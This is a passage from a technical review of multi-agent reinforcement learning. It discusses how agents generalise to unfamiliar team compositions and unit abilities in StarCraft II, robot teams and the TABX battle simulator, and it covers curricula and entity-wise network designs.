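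Numerical descriptions worked better. In another set of fights, Mahajan and colleagues reduced the health or accuracy of the learners' units by a total equal to one unit's full health or accuracy. Three Marines, which are basic ranged infantry, might have accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Telling the agents these values helped in the easier fights, especially when accuracy was reduced in teams of eight Marines or of three Stalkers and five Zealots.

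Accuracy is probably the easiest ability to cope with because it hardly changes the tactics. A team with poor aim should still concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time. Reduced health matters more in a small team, because losing one Marine's worth of hit points takes away a third of the total for a team of three, compared with an eighth for a team of eight.

These fights differ from the mixed-army fights in more than how abilities are described. The learners' side was weakened while the enemy stayed the same, and no unit received a new weapon or range. The better results therefore can't be attributed to the numerical descriptions alone. The measurements were also fairly noisy, because each evaluation consisted of only 16 fights in each of five training runs. At a win rate near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 6 points, which could hide a small benefit from the type labels.

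### Robots that know their load and sensor range

*Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) compares robots told their abilities with robots told only their identity numbers. In the first task, a team must deliver set amounts of lumber and concrete to a building site without bringing too much. A robot's capability vector lists how much of each material it can carry.

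In the second task, each robot has a sensor with a certain radius, and the team has to form a connected network with as little overlap as possible. The reward for a pair of robots depends on the gap between the edges of their sensor areas, *D* = distance − (*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the radii:

- if the areas overlap, the pair earns 0.05 − 0.9|*D*|;
- otherwise, it earns −0.05 − 1.1|*D*|.

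Robots with radii of 0.3 and 0.5 metres should therefore stand just under 0.8 metres apart, which earns them nearly 0.05. If the first robot assumed that its partner's radius was also 0.3 metres and stopped 0.6 metres away, the pair would earn −0.13. The first robot can't work out the right distance from its own radius alone.

Howell and colleagues trained five kinds of policy:

| What a robot knows about itself | What it receives from the others |
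|---|---|
| Identity number | Nothing |
| Identity number | Observations and identity numbers |
| Abilities | Nothing |
| Abilities | Observations |
| Abilities | Observations and abilities |

The robots communicated through a graph network, which converts each robot's data into a list of numbers and then, for each robot, adds up the lists from its neighbours. A sum works for any number of neighbours, so the same policy can run in a team of a different size.

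Howell and colleagues trained policies on five teams of four robots. On those teams, policies given the robots' identity numbers did about as well as policies given their abilities, apart from some weaknesses in individual designs. The researchers then drew 100 new teams of three, four and five from the same 20 robots. On these new teams, all three types of policy given abilities did better than both types given identity numbers, in both tasks. The advantage in material transport held in teams of 8, 10 and 15.

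The robots in this test were all familiar, so every identity number had trained weights. The identity policies probably failed because each of the 20 robots belonged to only one training team, so its number also revealed its three teammates. A network could learn what robot 7 should do without learning why, and that behaviour might not suit a new team. Howell and colleagues similarly suggest that these policies overfitted the link between number and behaviour.

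A further test used new robots with abilities that no training robot had. Only the ability-aware policies could be tested, because there was no sensible way to number the new robots. In the sensor task, robots that shared their abilities did best, followed by those that shared only observations, with those that communicated nothing far behind. In material transport, robots that did not share their abilities did better than those that did. Robots in this task can see how much material the site still needs, and Howell and colleagues think this lets the team coordinate without much communication.

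The new sensor radii came from the same range as the training radii, 0.2 to 0.6 metres, so this tested interpolation. Howell and colleagues also ran the sensor policies on real robots in the Robotarium, a public testbed at Georgia Tech. The policies with communication built working networks in teams of three and four. The policy without communication steered robots towards one another so often that it triggered the testbed's collision-prevention system.

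### Turning abilities into policy weights

Adding abilities to a robot's observations is simple, but it limits how the first layer can use them. Suppose a robot scores a fire by −*wd* + *vs*, where *d* is the distance to the fire, *s* is the robot's speed, and *w* and *v* are fixed weights. Extra speed then raises the score by the same amount for every fire, although speed matters more for fires that are farther away. More layers can approximate this, but a better form would be −*w*(*s*)*d*, in which the weight on distance depends on speed.

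A hypernetwork does this by producing the weights of another network. Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, short for capability-aware shared hypernetworks, apply it to robot teams. At each step, robot *i* computes

*z*ᵢ = *f*(*o*ᵢ), θᵢ = *h*(*o*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *C*₋ᵢ), *a*ᵢ = *g*(*z*ᵢ; θᵢ).

The encoder *f* summarises the robot's observations *o*ᵢ. The hypernetwork *h* takes the observations, the robot's own abilities *c*ᵢ and its teammates' abilities *C*₋ᵢ, and outputs the weights θᵢ. The small network *g* uses those weights to choose an action. All robots share *f* and *h*, but each gets its own θᵢ, so two robots in the same place can respond differently.

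Fu and colleagues compared this design with two ordinary networks, one that had no ability information and one that received it as extra input. All three had a form of memory. In one task, three robots put out two fires, and in the other, four robots mine two materials. These are the shares of successful episodes in familiar teams and in new ones:

| Task and algorithm | No ability information: familiar / new | Extra input: familiar / new | Hypernetwork: familiar / new |
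|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.96 / 0.67 |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.43 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Mining, QMIX | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| Mining, MAPPO | 0.61 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.83 |

In every comparison, the hypernetwork had the highest success rate in new teams, with 60% to 80% fewer trainable parameters. But results varied a lot between the ten training runs. If the published spreads are standard deviations across runs, the hypernetwork's lead over the extra-input network exceeds two standard errors only in firefighting with MAPPO (0.68 against 0.43). The clearest gains came from imitation learning, where the robots learned from an expert and had far less data. With imitation learning, the hypernetwork succeeded in 92% of episodes in new firefighting teams and the extra-input network in 8%, although this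 comparison used only three runs.

These tests are harder than those of Howell and colleagues because many of the new abilities lie outside the training range. They also combine abilities in ways not seen in training. The firefighting robots in training had water capacities of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, always paired with accelerations of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, whereas a test robot might have a capacity of 0.21 and an acceleration of 2.94. Training on the original robots could not show whether capacity or acceleration should decide a robot's role. This is like the problem with same-type armies, except that the two inputs that always vary together describe the same agent.

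The mining test may have been easier than training in one respect, because every four-robot test team could carry 3.25 units of material at a time, while a training team could carry 2.

Bigger teams were harder. When Fu and colleagues trained 12 firefighters with QMIX, the hypernetwork's success rate fell from 0.97 in familiar teams to 0.33 in new ones, though the extra-input network reached only 0.09. In mining with 12 robots and MAPPO, the hypernetwork did worse in new teams than the network without any ability information (0.71 against 0.90). Fu and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it.

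They also ran two tasks on real robots, with five episodes for each design. In one, two robots with sensors and two with capture devices looked for prey. The hypernetwork earned 96.6 points on average, compared with 31.0 for the extra-input network and 69.4 for the network without ability information. In the other, a transport task, the three designs scored almost the same. These robots' abilities came from the training values, so the trials mainly tested the move from simulation to hardware.

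In another simulated test, one robot lost 75% of an ability halfway through an episode, and the policy received the new value. The hypernetwork still scored highest, but only because it started ahead. Both it and the extra-input network lost about 3 points in the transport task, but in the prey task the hypernetwork lost 19 points and the extra-input network lost 10.

### Labels and measurements side by side

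Two recent studies compare labels with measurements more directly. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, trained wheeled robots to reach their goals without colliding. Some of the robots can move in any direction, while others have to turn like a car. One version of the policy received a one-hot label for each robot model. Another received a profile of how much the robot could change its velocity in each direction within a short time, given its current motion.

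When all the robot models had appeared in training, the two versions did about equally well. Kim and colleagues also left car-like robots out of training, so the car-like label was never active, and then tested teams of 128. On the car-like robots, the version given the profile scored about 33 percentage points higher than the version given the label in reaching goals safely, and about 42 points higher in avoiding collisions.

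A simpler profile, which listed everything a model could do regardless of its current motion, scored between the full profile and the label. It trailed the full profile by about 15 and 23 points on the same two measures, which implies a lead of about 18 points over the label on both. Small changes to a known ability had little effect. When a policy trained on cars that could turn their wheels by up to 40° was tested with limits of 30° and 50°, its success rate changed by at most 2.9 points. Kim and colleagues also tried the policies on five physical robots. In the run they illustrate, the profile policy avoided all collisions after a forward-only robot joined, but the label policies did not.

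The humanoids of Cao and colleagues show how much of the benefit comes from knowing about others. These are the percentages of successful carries, averaged over teams of two, four and eight with different bodies:

| Body information | Familiar bodies | New bodies |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from which joints can move | 80.5 | 76.5 |
| Identity label | 84.0 | Not possible |
| Own measurements | 89.4 | 85.2 |
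| Own and teammates' measurements | 93.0 | 89.8 |

An agent's own measurements add about 9 points, and its teammates' add another 4 or 5. The agents can also see how their teammates move, which may give them some of the same information. Success fell to 71.2% when Cao and colleagues gave each agent a teammate's measurements in place of its own, so the policy does use the measurements.

### Why the robots did better than the armies

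Part of the difference comes from what the experimenters compared. In the StarCraft tests, every agent knew its own type, and only the information about its teammates varied. Most of the robot tests compare agents that know their own abilities with agents that don't. In material transport, Howell and colleagues' best policy received no information about its teammates. If knowing their own abilities matters as much to other agents as it does to the table carriers, the StarCraft experiments measured only the smaller of the two effects. The sensor task is the strongest evidence that information about teammates can matter too.

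Whether a description uses labels or measured attributes probably matters less for familiar types than for new ones. A network given the labels of Stalkers, Zealots and Colossi could in principle learn everything about them. Measured attributes would add only a hint about which types are similar, for example that Stalkers and Colossi both attack from a distance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, with little difference between labels and measurements until a new model appeared. Mahajan and colleagues didn't rerun the StarCraft hard split with range, speed and health in place of labels, which would test this.

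The robots' tasks are also simpler. A team's total load is the sum of what its robots carry, and one formula gives the right distance between any two sensors. These tasks are close to the linear model that Mahajan and colleagues use to derive their bounds, a model that leaves out synergies such as Zealots shielding Stalkers. The robots also have no enemies, whereas a new StarCraft army faces a new opposing army.

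The table carriers gained less from training in mixed teams than Duan and colleagues' five-unit armies did, though the comparison is rough. After training only with identical partners, the carriers succeeded in 86.4% of carries in mixed teams of familiar bodies. Further training in mixed teams raised this to 93.0%, and part of that gain may come from the extra practice. For the five-unit armies, training in random teams instead of same-type ones added 38 points. A carrier does much the same job whoever holds the other end of the table, so it had less to learn from mixed teams.

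An engineer can sometimes specify by hand how agents' abilities combine. Morales (2026), in *Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, trains diffusion models on demonstrations of each agent alone, then imposes the conditions under which agents can combine their abilities as constraints while the models generate a joint plan. Morales proves that the method can produce every team plan that meets the constraints, although the demonstrations contain no cooperation. It also needs no retraining when agents join or leave. The method works for physical conditions that someone can write down in advance, but the tactics of a mixed army may be difficult to specify this way.

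### When nobody announces the abilities

All these designs assume that accurate descriptions of the agents' abilities are available. A robot's specification sheet can provide one, but the sheet may no longer be accurate once a motor has worn. Human partners have no such sheet, and enemies have good reason to keep their abilities secret.

A network with memory might be able to infer abilities from its observations. In the tests of Fu and colleagues, the network without ability information had memory, yet with QMIX it succeeded in only 54% of episodes with familiar firefighting teams, compared with 97% for the network that received the abilities as input. A robot's speed is visible as soon as it moves, but its water capacity may not be visible until it reaches a fire.

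In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) present an agent that explicitly infers its partner's abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the partner can pick up a plate. The agent guesses many such lists, simulates how the pair would act if each were true, and keeps the guesses whose simulations resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, it inferred almost the whole list correctly after five tasks. It was less accurate in Overcooked, a cooking game in which many plans work equally well.

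A partner who never chops onions may be unable to, or may just prefer other jobs. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 recordings from 15 people playing Overcooked and found that they often strayed from the plan the agent considered best. The agent's estimates of their abilities improved substantially when it compared each recording with several plausible plans instead of one. The method still assumes that the agent knows the shared goal and that the partner can correct moves that conflict with the partner's own plan. It also covers only one partner over several tasks, whereas an agent in a ten-unit army would have to work out the abilities of nine teammates during one fight.

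## Training on randomly drawn teams and unit attributes

An obvious remedy for agents that fail with unfamiliar mixes is to train them on many more mixes. A simulator can easily draw a new team for every fight, or give each unit new health, speed and damage. Training on random teams makes MAPPO much better at fighting in mixed StarCraft II armies. Random attributes have worked less well so far. In a newer battle simulator, agents trained with them won fewer than half of their test fights, most of which used unfamiliar line-ups.

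### Drawing new teams and exploring old ones

Duan and colleagues argue that better exploration cannot prepare an agent for combinations that its training environment never generates. This may sound like an argument against training on more teams, but exploration and random team draws change different things. Let *p*(*z*) be the probability that the environment draws team *z*, and let *d*_π(*s* | *z*) be how often an agent with policy π reaches state *s* in fights with that team. Over the whole of training, the agent meets state *s* with frequency

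*d*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *d*_π(*s* | *z*).

Exploration changes *d*_π. An agent that tries unusual actions might discover an ambush, or learn what happens if it retreats. But if *p*(*z*) is zero for a team, that team's term stays at zero whatever the agent tries. Drawing teams at random changes *p*(*z*), which the experimenter sets. Exploration therefore can't produce a missing mix, though adding the mix to the training fights can fix the problem.

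Training on large mixed teams also gives agents some practice in smaller mixes, because units die during a fight. A fight that starts with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side may end with one of each. Training on small teams gives no practice in larger ones, since no action adds a unit.

Even random draws can leave some teams almost unseen. Suppose agents train for 10 million steps, or 200,000 fights of 50 steps each. With SMACv2's unit probabilities and five units a side, they would meet a team of three Stalkers and two Zealots about 37,000 times, four Colossi and a Stalker about 45 times, and five Colossi about twice. With twenty units a side, there are 231 possible compositions, and the 66 that have ten or more Colossi would come up once or twice in total. Drawing all compositions equally often would give agents more practice with these rare teams but less with the common ones.

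### What random teams changed in StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 after finding that almost blind MAPPO policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity number, matched fully informed ones in several scenarios of the original SMAC. In others, such as 27 Marines against 30, the blind policies did clearly worse but still won often. After they also tried QMIX on the scenarios that blind MAPPO had not fully solved, only four SMAC scenarios remained in which neither algorithm learned a good blind policy.

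The blind policies could still use the simulator's list of legal actions. An attack is legal only when its target is within range, so the list shows which enemies are close. Even so, an agent that can win with so little information has mostly memorised a sequence of moves. On SMACv2, where teams and starting positions change from fight to fight, blind policies failed in every scenario.

Ellis and colleagues then measured how much QMIX's value estimates depend on what the agents observe. They trained a second network to reproduce the estimates of a finished QMIX team while they hid part of its input. If the second network does nearly as well without some piece of information, the original estimates probably depend little on it. These are its errors in five-against-five fights, as a percentage of the average value:

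| Race | Nothing hidden | Allies hidden | Enemies hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 17.9 |
| Terran | 9.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| Zerg | 15.7 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 33 |

Hiding everything added 12 to 18 percentage points to the error, compared with at most 7 in the original SMAC. Enemy health was the most important single item. None of the tests hid unit types alone, so they don't show how much a trained team uses the types of the units around it. The tests also measure value estimates, not the agents' choice of actions.

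More direct evidence about team composition comes from tests in which Ellis and colleagues removed one source of variety at a time. They trained MAPPO in five-unit fights for each race and found the following:

- With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its fights.
- With random positions but only one unit type, the easiest type gave a much higher win rate than the usual random teams. For the Protoss and Zerg, this was the type that fights at close quarters.
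- Giving all units the same attack and sight ranges made the fights only slightly easier.
- Removing the network's memory lowered the win rate considerably, although agents still learned reasonable policies.

The result for fixed positions strongly supports the coverage argument. Team compositions presumably remained random in that test, so MAPPO learned to win with nearly all of the common mixes after practising them. Random teams become difficult when positions are also random, and Ellis and colleagues likewise conclude that the combination of the two explains the benchmark's difficulty.

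The high win rate in the same-type result may also partly reflect a weakness in the opponent. Ellis and colleagues noticed that the enemy controller chases aggressively, so agents can lure its units out of position, and that this is easier to exploit with close-range units.

### How well agents do on SMACv2

In their main experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained four algorithms for 10 million steps with three seeds each. They describe win rates as "roughly even" in fights between equal numbers and "very low" when the enemy had extra units, especially in 20 against 23. QMIX generally performed best. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, so giving MAPPO's central critic the full state helped little. When the teams were equal in size, larger fights were no harder than small ones, which is encouraging because larger teams have many more possible compositions.

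Scores have since risen but are still far from perfect. *MAGIC* (2026), a method that uses agents' causal influence on one another, won 66.5% of five-against-five Protoss fights, one of the highest scores in 2026. In the same tests, MAPPO won 47.5% and QMIX 36.8%. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program, before training, that determines which messages agents exchange. After 3 million steps, their agents won 58.0% of Protoss fights, 67.9% of Terran fights and 42.2% of Zerg fights.

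Comparisons between papers are unreliable, even for a single algorithm. After about 3 million steps on the same Protoss scenario, QMIX won 48.4% of fights in the experiments of Bae and colleagues but 26.0% in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026). That gap is larger than the improvement most new methods report. Comparisons also depend on the measure used. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that earns slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but wins about as often. The paper argues that reward is the better measure when the two disagree, because agents train to maximise it. However, a team can earn more reward by doing more damage in fights it still loses.

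Hidden information accounts for some of the remaining defeats. Bae and colleagues also let QMIX agents use the full state during fights, which raised their win rate from 48.4% to 56.4% for the Protoss, from 61.7% to 64.8% for the Terrans and from 34.8% to 40.1% for the Zerg. In *HiComm*, giving MAPPO agents everything their teammates could see raised the average Protoss reward from 14.8 to 17.4. Even with the full state, though, QMIX lost more than two fights in five as the Protoss. A much higher win rate should be possible when the armies are equal. Mahajan and colleagues used identical armies in their own StarCraft tests to ensure that the best possible win rate would be close to 100%.

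None of these scores measures out-of-combination generalisation. Ellis and colleagues write that SMACv2 requires agents to generalise to "previously unseen settings", which is true in that a test fight almost never repeats the exact positions of a training fight. The training and test teams come from the same distribution, although Bae and colleagues write that the benchmark "introduces severe distribution shifts". An agent could win 67% of fights by practising each common mix separately, even if it could not handle a mix it had never trained on.

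### A simulator with adjustable units

StarCraft's unit types have fixed attributes, so random teams only recombine a few known types. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator in which the experimenter can also change the units' attributes between fights. It runs many fights in parallel on a graphics card and doesn't need to recompile its code when the units change. Training for 50 million steps with random unit attributes took 18 to 47 minutes.

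The simulator has nine unit types, including healers. These are the default values of some of them:

| Unit | Health | Speed | Damage | Attack range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 60 | 1.1 | 14 | 2.5 |
| King | 346 | 1.2 | 46 | 3.2 |
| Mammoth | 685 | 1.2 | 20 | 3 |
| Archer | 40 | 1.0 | 28 | 27 |
| Cannon | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Healer | 25 | 1.0 | heals 7 | 10 |

Fighting is more awkward than in StarCraft. Each unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it and has to turn to look elsewhere. An attack hits the nearest enemy within a rectangle ahead of the unit, so the agent has to aim by moving and turning. Lava damages units, swamps slow them down and bushes hide them.

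Agents receive the current health, maximum health, speed, damage and attack range of every unit they can see. Similar measured attributes helped robots in teams with new abilities, so a failure to generalise here would be hard to attribute to missing descriptions of the units in view.

For the generalisation test, Lee and colleagues trained MAPPO separately in four scenarios, with five seeds each. The two sides have different armies in each scenario. In one, two Farmers, a Mammoth and two Archers fight two Assassins and a King. One set of runs varied the units' maximum health, speed and attack damage during training, and another varied the terrain instead. The enemies followed a rule-based "novice" policy that replaces half of its actions with random ones.

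### How a curriculum picks its levels

A level is one complete setting of the adjustable values. The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws every level at random. The agent then spends a lot of time in fights from which it learns little, such as those where its team is too weak to win or too strong to lose. An adaptive curriculum is designed to choose more useful levels as the agent improves.

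Many curricula look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's current return. Nobody knows the best possible return, so the algorithm has to estimate regret from the fights it has seen. The TABX software provides two estimates:

Positive value loss = (1/*T*) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜᵀ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/*T*) Σₜ ( *R*ₘₐₓ − *V*(*s*ₜ) ).

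Here *T* is the length of the fight and *V* is the critic's value estimate. The term δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ) measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later δ terms. *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. A high score means either that fights went better than the critic predicted or that the agent once did much better than the critic now predicts.

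Lee and colleagues compared domain randomisation with four curricula:

- Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores up to 4,000 levels. In 80% of cases it replays one of these, favouring high scores and levels it has not used recently. Otherwise it draws a new level.
- Robust PLR trains the agent only on replayed levels. It uses new levels just to calculate their scores.
- ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, so that a useful level can gradually turn into a harder one.
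- Sampling for learnability (SFL) prefers levels that the agent wins about half the time. If the agent wins with probability *q*, the score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 and 0 for a level that the agent always wins or always loses.

The replay settings give the highest-scoring levels much more weight than the rest. Lee and colleagues rank levels by score and use a temperature of 0.3. Under the standard PLR rule, a level's weight is (1/rank) raised to the power 1/0.3, so the second-ranked level gets a tenth of the weight of the first and the third gets about a fortieth. The preference for levels that have not been sampled recently restores some variety, but the agent still sees a narrower range of fights than it would under domain randomisation.

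All of these scores can also be high when a fight depends on luck rather than on anything the agent could learn. Suppose chance decides a fight with even odds, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. A perfect critic predicts 0. The positive value loss is then above zero whenever the agent wins, and the maximum Monte Carlo score stays near 1 after the first win. SFL gives such a fight the highest possible score. When enemies act randomly half the time, luck may decide a fair number of fights, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether this affected their curricula.

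### Fewer than half of the fights won

On average, every method won fewer than half of its test fights with unseen unit specifications. Domain randomisation did significantly better than the replay-based curricula in these fights. With new terrain, most methods improved substantially during training, and the replay-based curricula did about as well as domain randomisation. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents need exposure to a wide range of unit attributes because these attributes affect how an agent's own actions work.

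They attribute the low scores partly to the number of attributes that vary at once. This is doubtful, because the unit settings do not have far more dimensions than the terrain. Three attributes for each of five to nine friendly units give 15 to 27 numbers, and the total would be between 24 and 54 if the enemies' attributes varied too. The terrain has 36 numbers, since each of its six patches has a type, two coordinates, two widths and a strength.

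Their other explanation, that attributes cover a wider range of difficulty, is more convincing. When Lee and colleagues varied only one attribute at a time, agents trained with varying health won substantially less often than those trained with varying speed or damage, although each group had one varying number per unit. Among the default units, health ranges from 25 to 685, while the fastest unit is less than three times as fast as the slowest. An Archer needs one hit to kill a Healer and 25 to kill a Mammoth. Random health can therefore make a fight trivial or hopeless, and the agent learns little from either.

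The three groups of agents differed in what varied during their training, so this comparison does not establish that new health values are the hardest to handle. If all three groups faced the same test teams, the agents with the most practice at unusual health values did worst, perhaps because they had wasted much of their training on fights they could not win.

It is also unclear how good a score below 50% is. The armies are unequal, unlike the mirrored ones in SMACv2, so some of the test fights may be very hard to win. Lee and colleagues did not train agents directly on the test line-ups, which would have given a realistic upper limit.

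### Most of the test teams contained a new unit type

The phrase "unseen unit specifications" suggests familiar units with new health, speed or damage. But the test scenarios listed in the appendix also change which units are on the friendly side. For each training scenario, Lee and colleagues tested the original line-up and three new ones against the same enemies. The 12 new line-ups are unfamiliar in different ways:

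| What is new on the friendly side | Line-ups |
|---|---|
| Only the numbers of familiar friendly types | 1 |
| A type that agents had met only as an enemy | 2 |
| A type absent from both sides in training | 9 |

The only line-up in the top row has a Mammoth and four Archers. Agents had trained with both types on their own side, so only the mix was new. The two line-ups in the middle row are also out-of-combination if friendly and enemy units count together, although controlling a Cannon is quite different from fighting against one.

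Six of the nine line-ups with a new type include a Cannon, which has an attack range of 40. The longest range in the corresponding training fights was the Archer's 27. Training varied health, speed and damage but not range, so however many levels the agents practised on, they never had to aim at a distance of 40 or coordinate with a unit that could. Domain randomisation could have covered this case only if it had also varied range.

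Team size may have changed as well. Lee and colleagues write that they kept the number of friendly units constant, but four of the 12 new line-ups, as listed, have one or two fewer units than in training. The published average also includes the original line-ups, which make up a quarter of the test scenarios and are presumably easier. Performance on the new line-ups may therefore be lower than this average.

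The terrain tests kept the original armies and changed only the ground, so the large difference between the results for new units and new terrain could come mainly from unfamiliar unit types. A fairer comparison would keep the original line-up and give its units new health, speed and damage values from within the training range. The per-scenario results for the original line-ups are the closest to this comparison, but Lee and colleagues plot them without giving exact numbers.

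### A language model as coach

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) replaces the numerical regret score with a small video language model. After each stage of training, the model receives a recording of one fight, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next SMAC scenario and difficulty level. The video is meant to show progress that the win rate misses. In one example, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last enemy. Their win rate was 0%, but the model recommended continuing with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

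Pantè and colleagues used 12 scenarios for training and kept three for testing. Each curriculum had 16 stages of 10 million steps. They did not test the agents zero-shot, because they considered such transfer "unlikely to succeed" in SMAC. Instead, the agents trained for another 10 million steps on each test scenario. These are the final win rates, averaged over five seeds:

| Training before the test scenario | 10 Marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side |
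|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Random scenarios | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Chosen by language model without video | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Robust PLR, positive value loss | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Robust PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chosen by language model with video | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The video made a large difference in the two scenarios with Stalkers and Zealots. In the Marine scenario, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the language model's curriculum performed differently from random training. Robust PLR again did poorly. Its curricula had little variety, and its agents ended up performing worse than agents trained from scratch, so narrow earlier training may have made it harder to learn something new.

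The scenario with four Zealots was fairly close to the training scenarios. Pantè and colleagues report that almost all of the curricula included three Stalkers against three Zealots and three Stalkers against five Zealots. The test lies between these two and adds no new unit type. Yet agents from random curricula won none of these fights, even after fine-tuning. Training on the neighbouring scenarios was not enough if the agents hadn't learned to win them. On three Stalkers against five Zealots, which requires long and careful kiting, only the agents with the video-based curriculum won any fights after fine-tuning, and they won 34%.

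Ordinary tuning can matter as much as the curriculum. With the best known settings for each scenario, MAPPO agents trained from scratch beat the video-based curriculum in two of the three tests, and reached 0.84 with the Marines. But finding those settings meant searching about 1,700 combinations for each scenario, which used roughly 100 times as much simulated fighting as one curriculum.

Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. After 10 million steps in a new scenario, the agents have had plenty of practice with its teams. A high score means that earlier training gave them a good starting point, which is useful, but it doesn't show how well they would have done in their first fight.

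### New values and new combinations

Drawing unit attributes at random can show whether agents cope with exact values they did not see in training. Suppose health varies between 50 and 300 during training. If an agent never saw a health of 173 but does well with it, it has probably learned something about health in general. A health of 600 is a harder test because the agent has to extrapolate beyond the training range.

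A team of six with three varying attributes per unit has 18 numbers. If each is either "low" or "high", there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Fifty million training steps, at 200 steps per fight, give 250,000 fights, so each combination comes up about once on average. With nine units there are 134 million combinations, and agents never meet most of them. Success on a fresh random draw would therefore require some generalisation, even though the draw comes from the training distribution.

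But every pair of values would still be common. If the simulator draws attributes independently, with low and high equally likely, a team of six has at least one low-health unit fighting beside a fast teammate in about 97% of levels. Training only on teams of a single unit type, by contrast, leaves out whole pairs, since a Stalker never fights beside a Zealot. An agent trained on random attributes could therefore do well on new patterns of 18 numbers and still fail on a pair it never met in training. To test for that failure with adjustable units, an experimenter would have to leave out a pair on purpose, for example by never putting a high-health unit beside a fast one during training.

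It is still unclear how many mixes of unit types agents need to practise. Existing studies range from the three same-type teams of Duan and colleagues to the 27 ten-unit teams of Mahajan and colleagues, but they used different algorithms and tests, so their results can't be combined to show how performance changes with the number of training mixes. A direct experiment would train the same algorithm on 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20 of the 21 five-unit compositions, with the same total number of fights, and test each version on the one composition left out of all five training sets. With five seeds and 40 minutes per run, the 25 runs would take about 17 hours on one graphics card in a simulator as fast as TABX.

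## Networks built to transfer between scenarios with different units

Training on random teams helps only if one network can play in all of them. Many policy networks can't, because a network built for five units a side has no inputs for a sixth. Researchers have largely solved this problem with networks that process each unit separately, using the same weights for all of them. Such a network can run in teams of almost any size and mix, but it may not fight well in them. One model won 99% of its fights with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, but only 9% with two Stalkers and three Zealots.

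### Why a fixed list of inputs breaks

In standard SMAC, an agent's observation is a single list of numbers, with a segment for the agent itself, each teammate and each enemy. Suppose every segment has 10 numbers. With five units a side, the agent receives 100 numbers: 10 about itself, 40 about its teammates and 50 about the enemies. With eight units a side, it receives 160. A first layer with 64 outputs has 6,400 weights for the smaller fight but would need 10,240 for the larger one, so a network trained on the smaller fight can't run on the larger one.

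The same problem affects training. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020) lists three places where QMIX needs a fixed number of units: the input to each agent's network, the number of agents' values that the mixing network combines, and the input to the hypernetwork that generates the mixing network's weights. The output of each agent's network also changes size with the number of enemies, because an agent has one attack action for each enemy.

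One workaround is to build the network for the largest expected fight and fill the unused slots with zeros. Zhang, Chen and colleagues object in *ADAPT* that this wastes computation in small fights and still fails when a fight has more units than the maximum. The weights for a slot that was always empty in training are also untrained, like those for the one-hot label of a unit type absent from training.

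A new mix of units can cause problems even when the team size stays the same, because each slot has its own weights. What the network learns about a Zealot in the second slot doesn't carry over to the fourth, and if Stalkers always fill the first two slots in training, the network never learns to interpret a Zealot there. Padded lists of actions also cause problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *MaskMA* that the same position in such a list can mean different things in fights of different sizes.

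### One item per unit

The alternative is to treat an observation as a collection of units, each described by its own short list of numbers. The same weights process every list, so the example above needs 640 weights however many units there are. The network then has to combine the results into an output of fixed length, which most of the methods here do with attention.

For each unit *i*, with description *x*ᵢ, the network computes a query *q*ᵢ = *W*_Q*x*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ = *W*_K*x*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ = *W*_V*x*ᵢ. The query represents what the unit needs to know, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The weight that unit *i* gives to unit *j* is

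*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₗ / √*d*),

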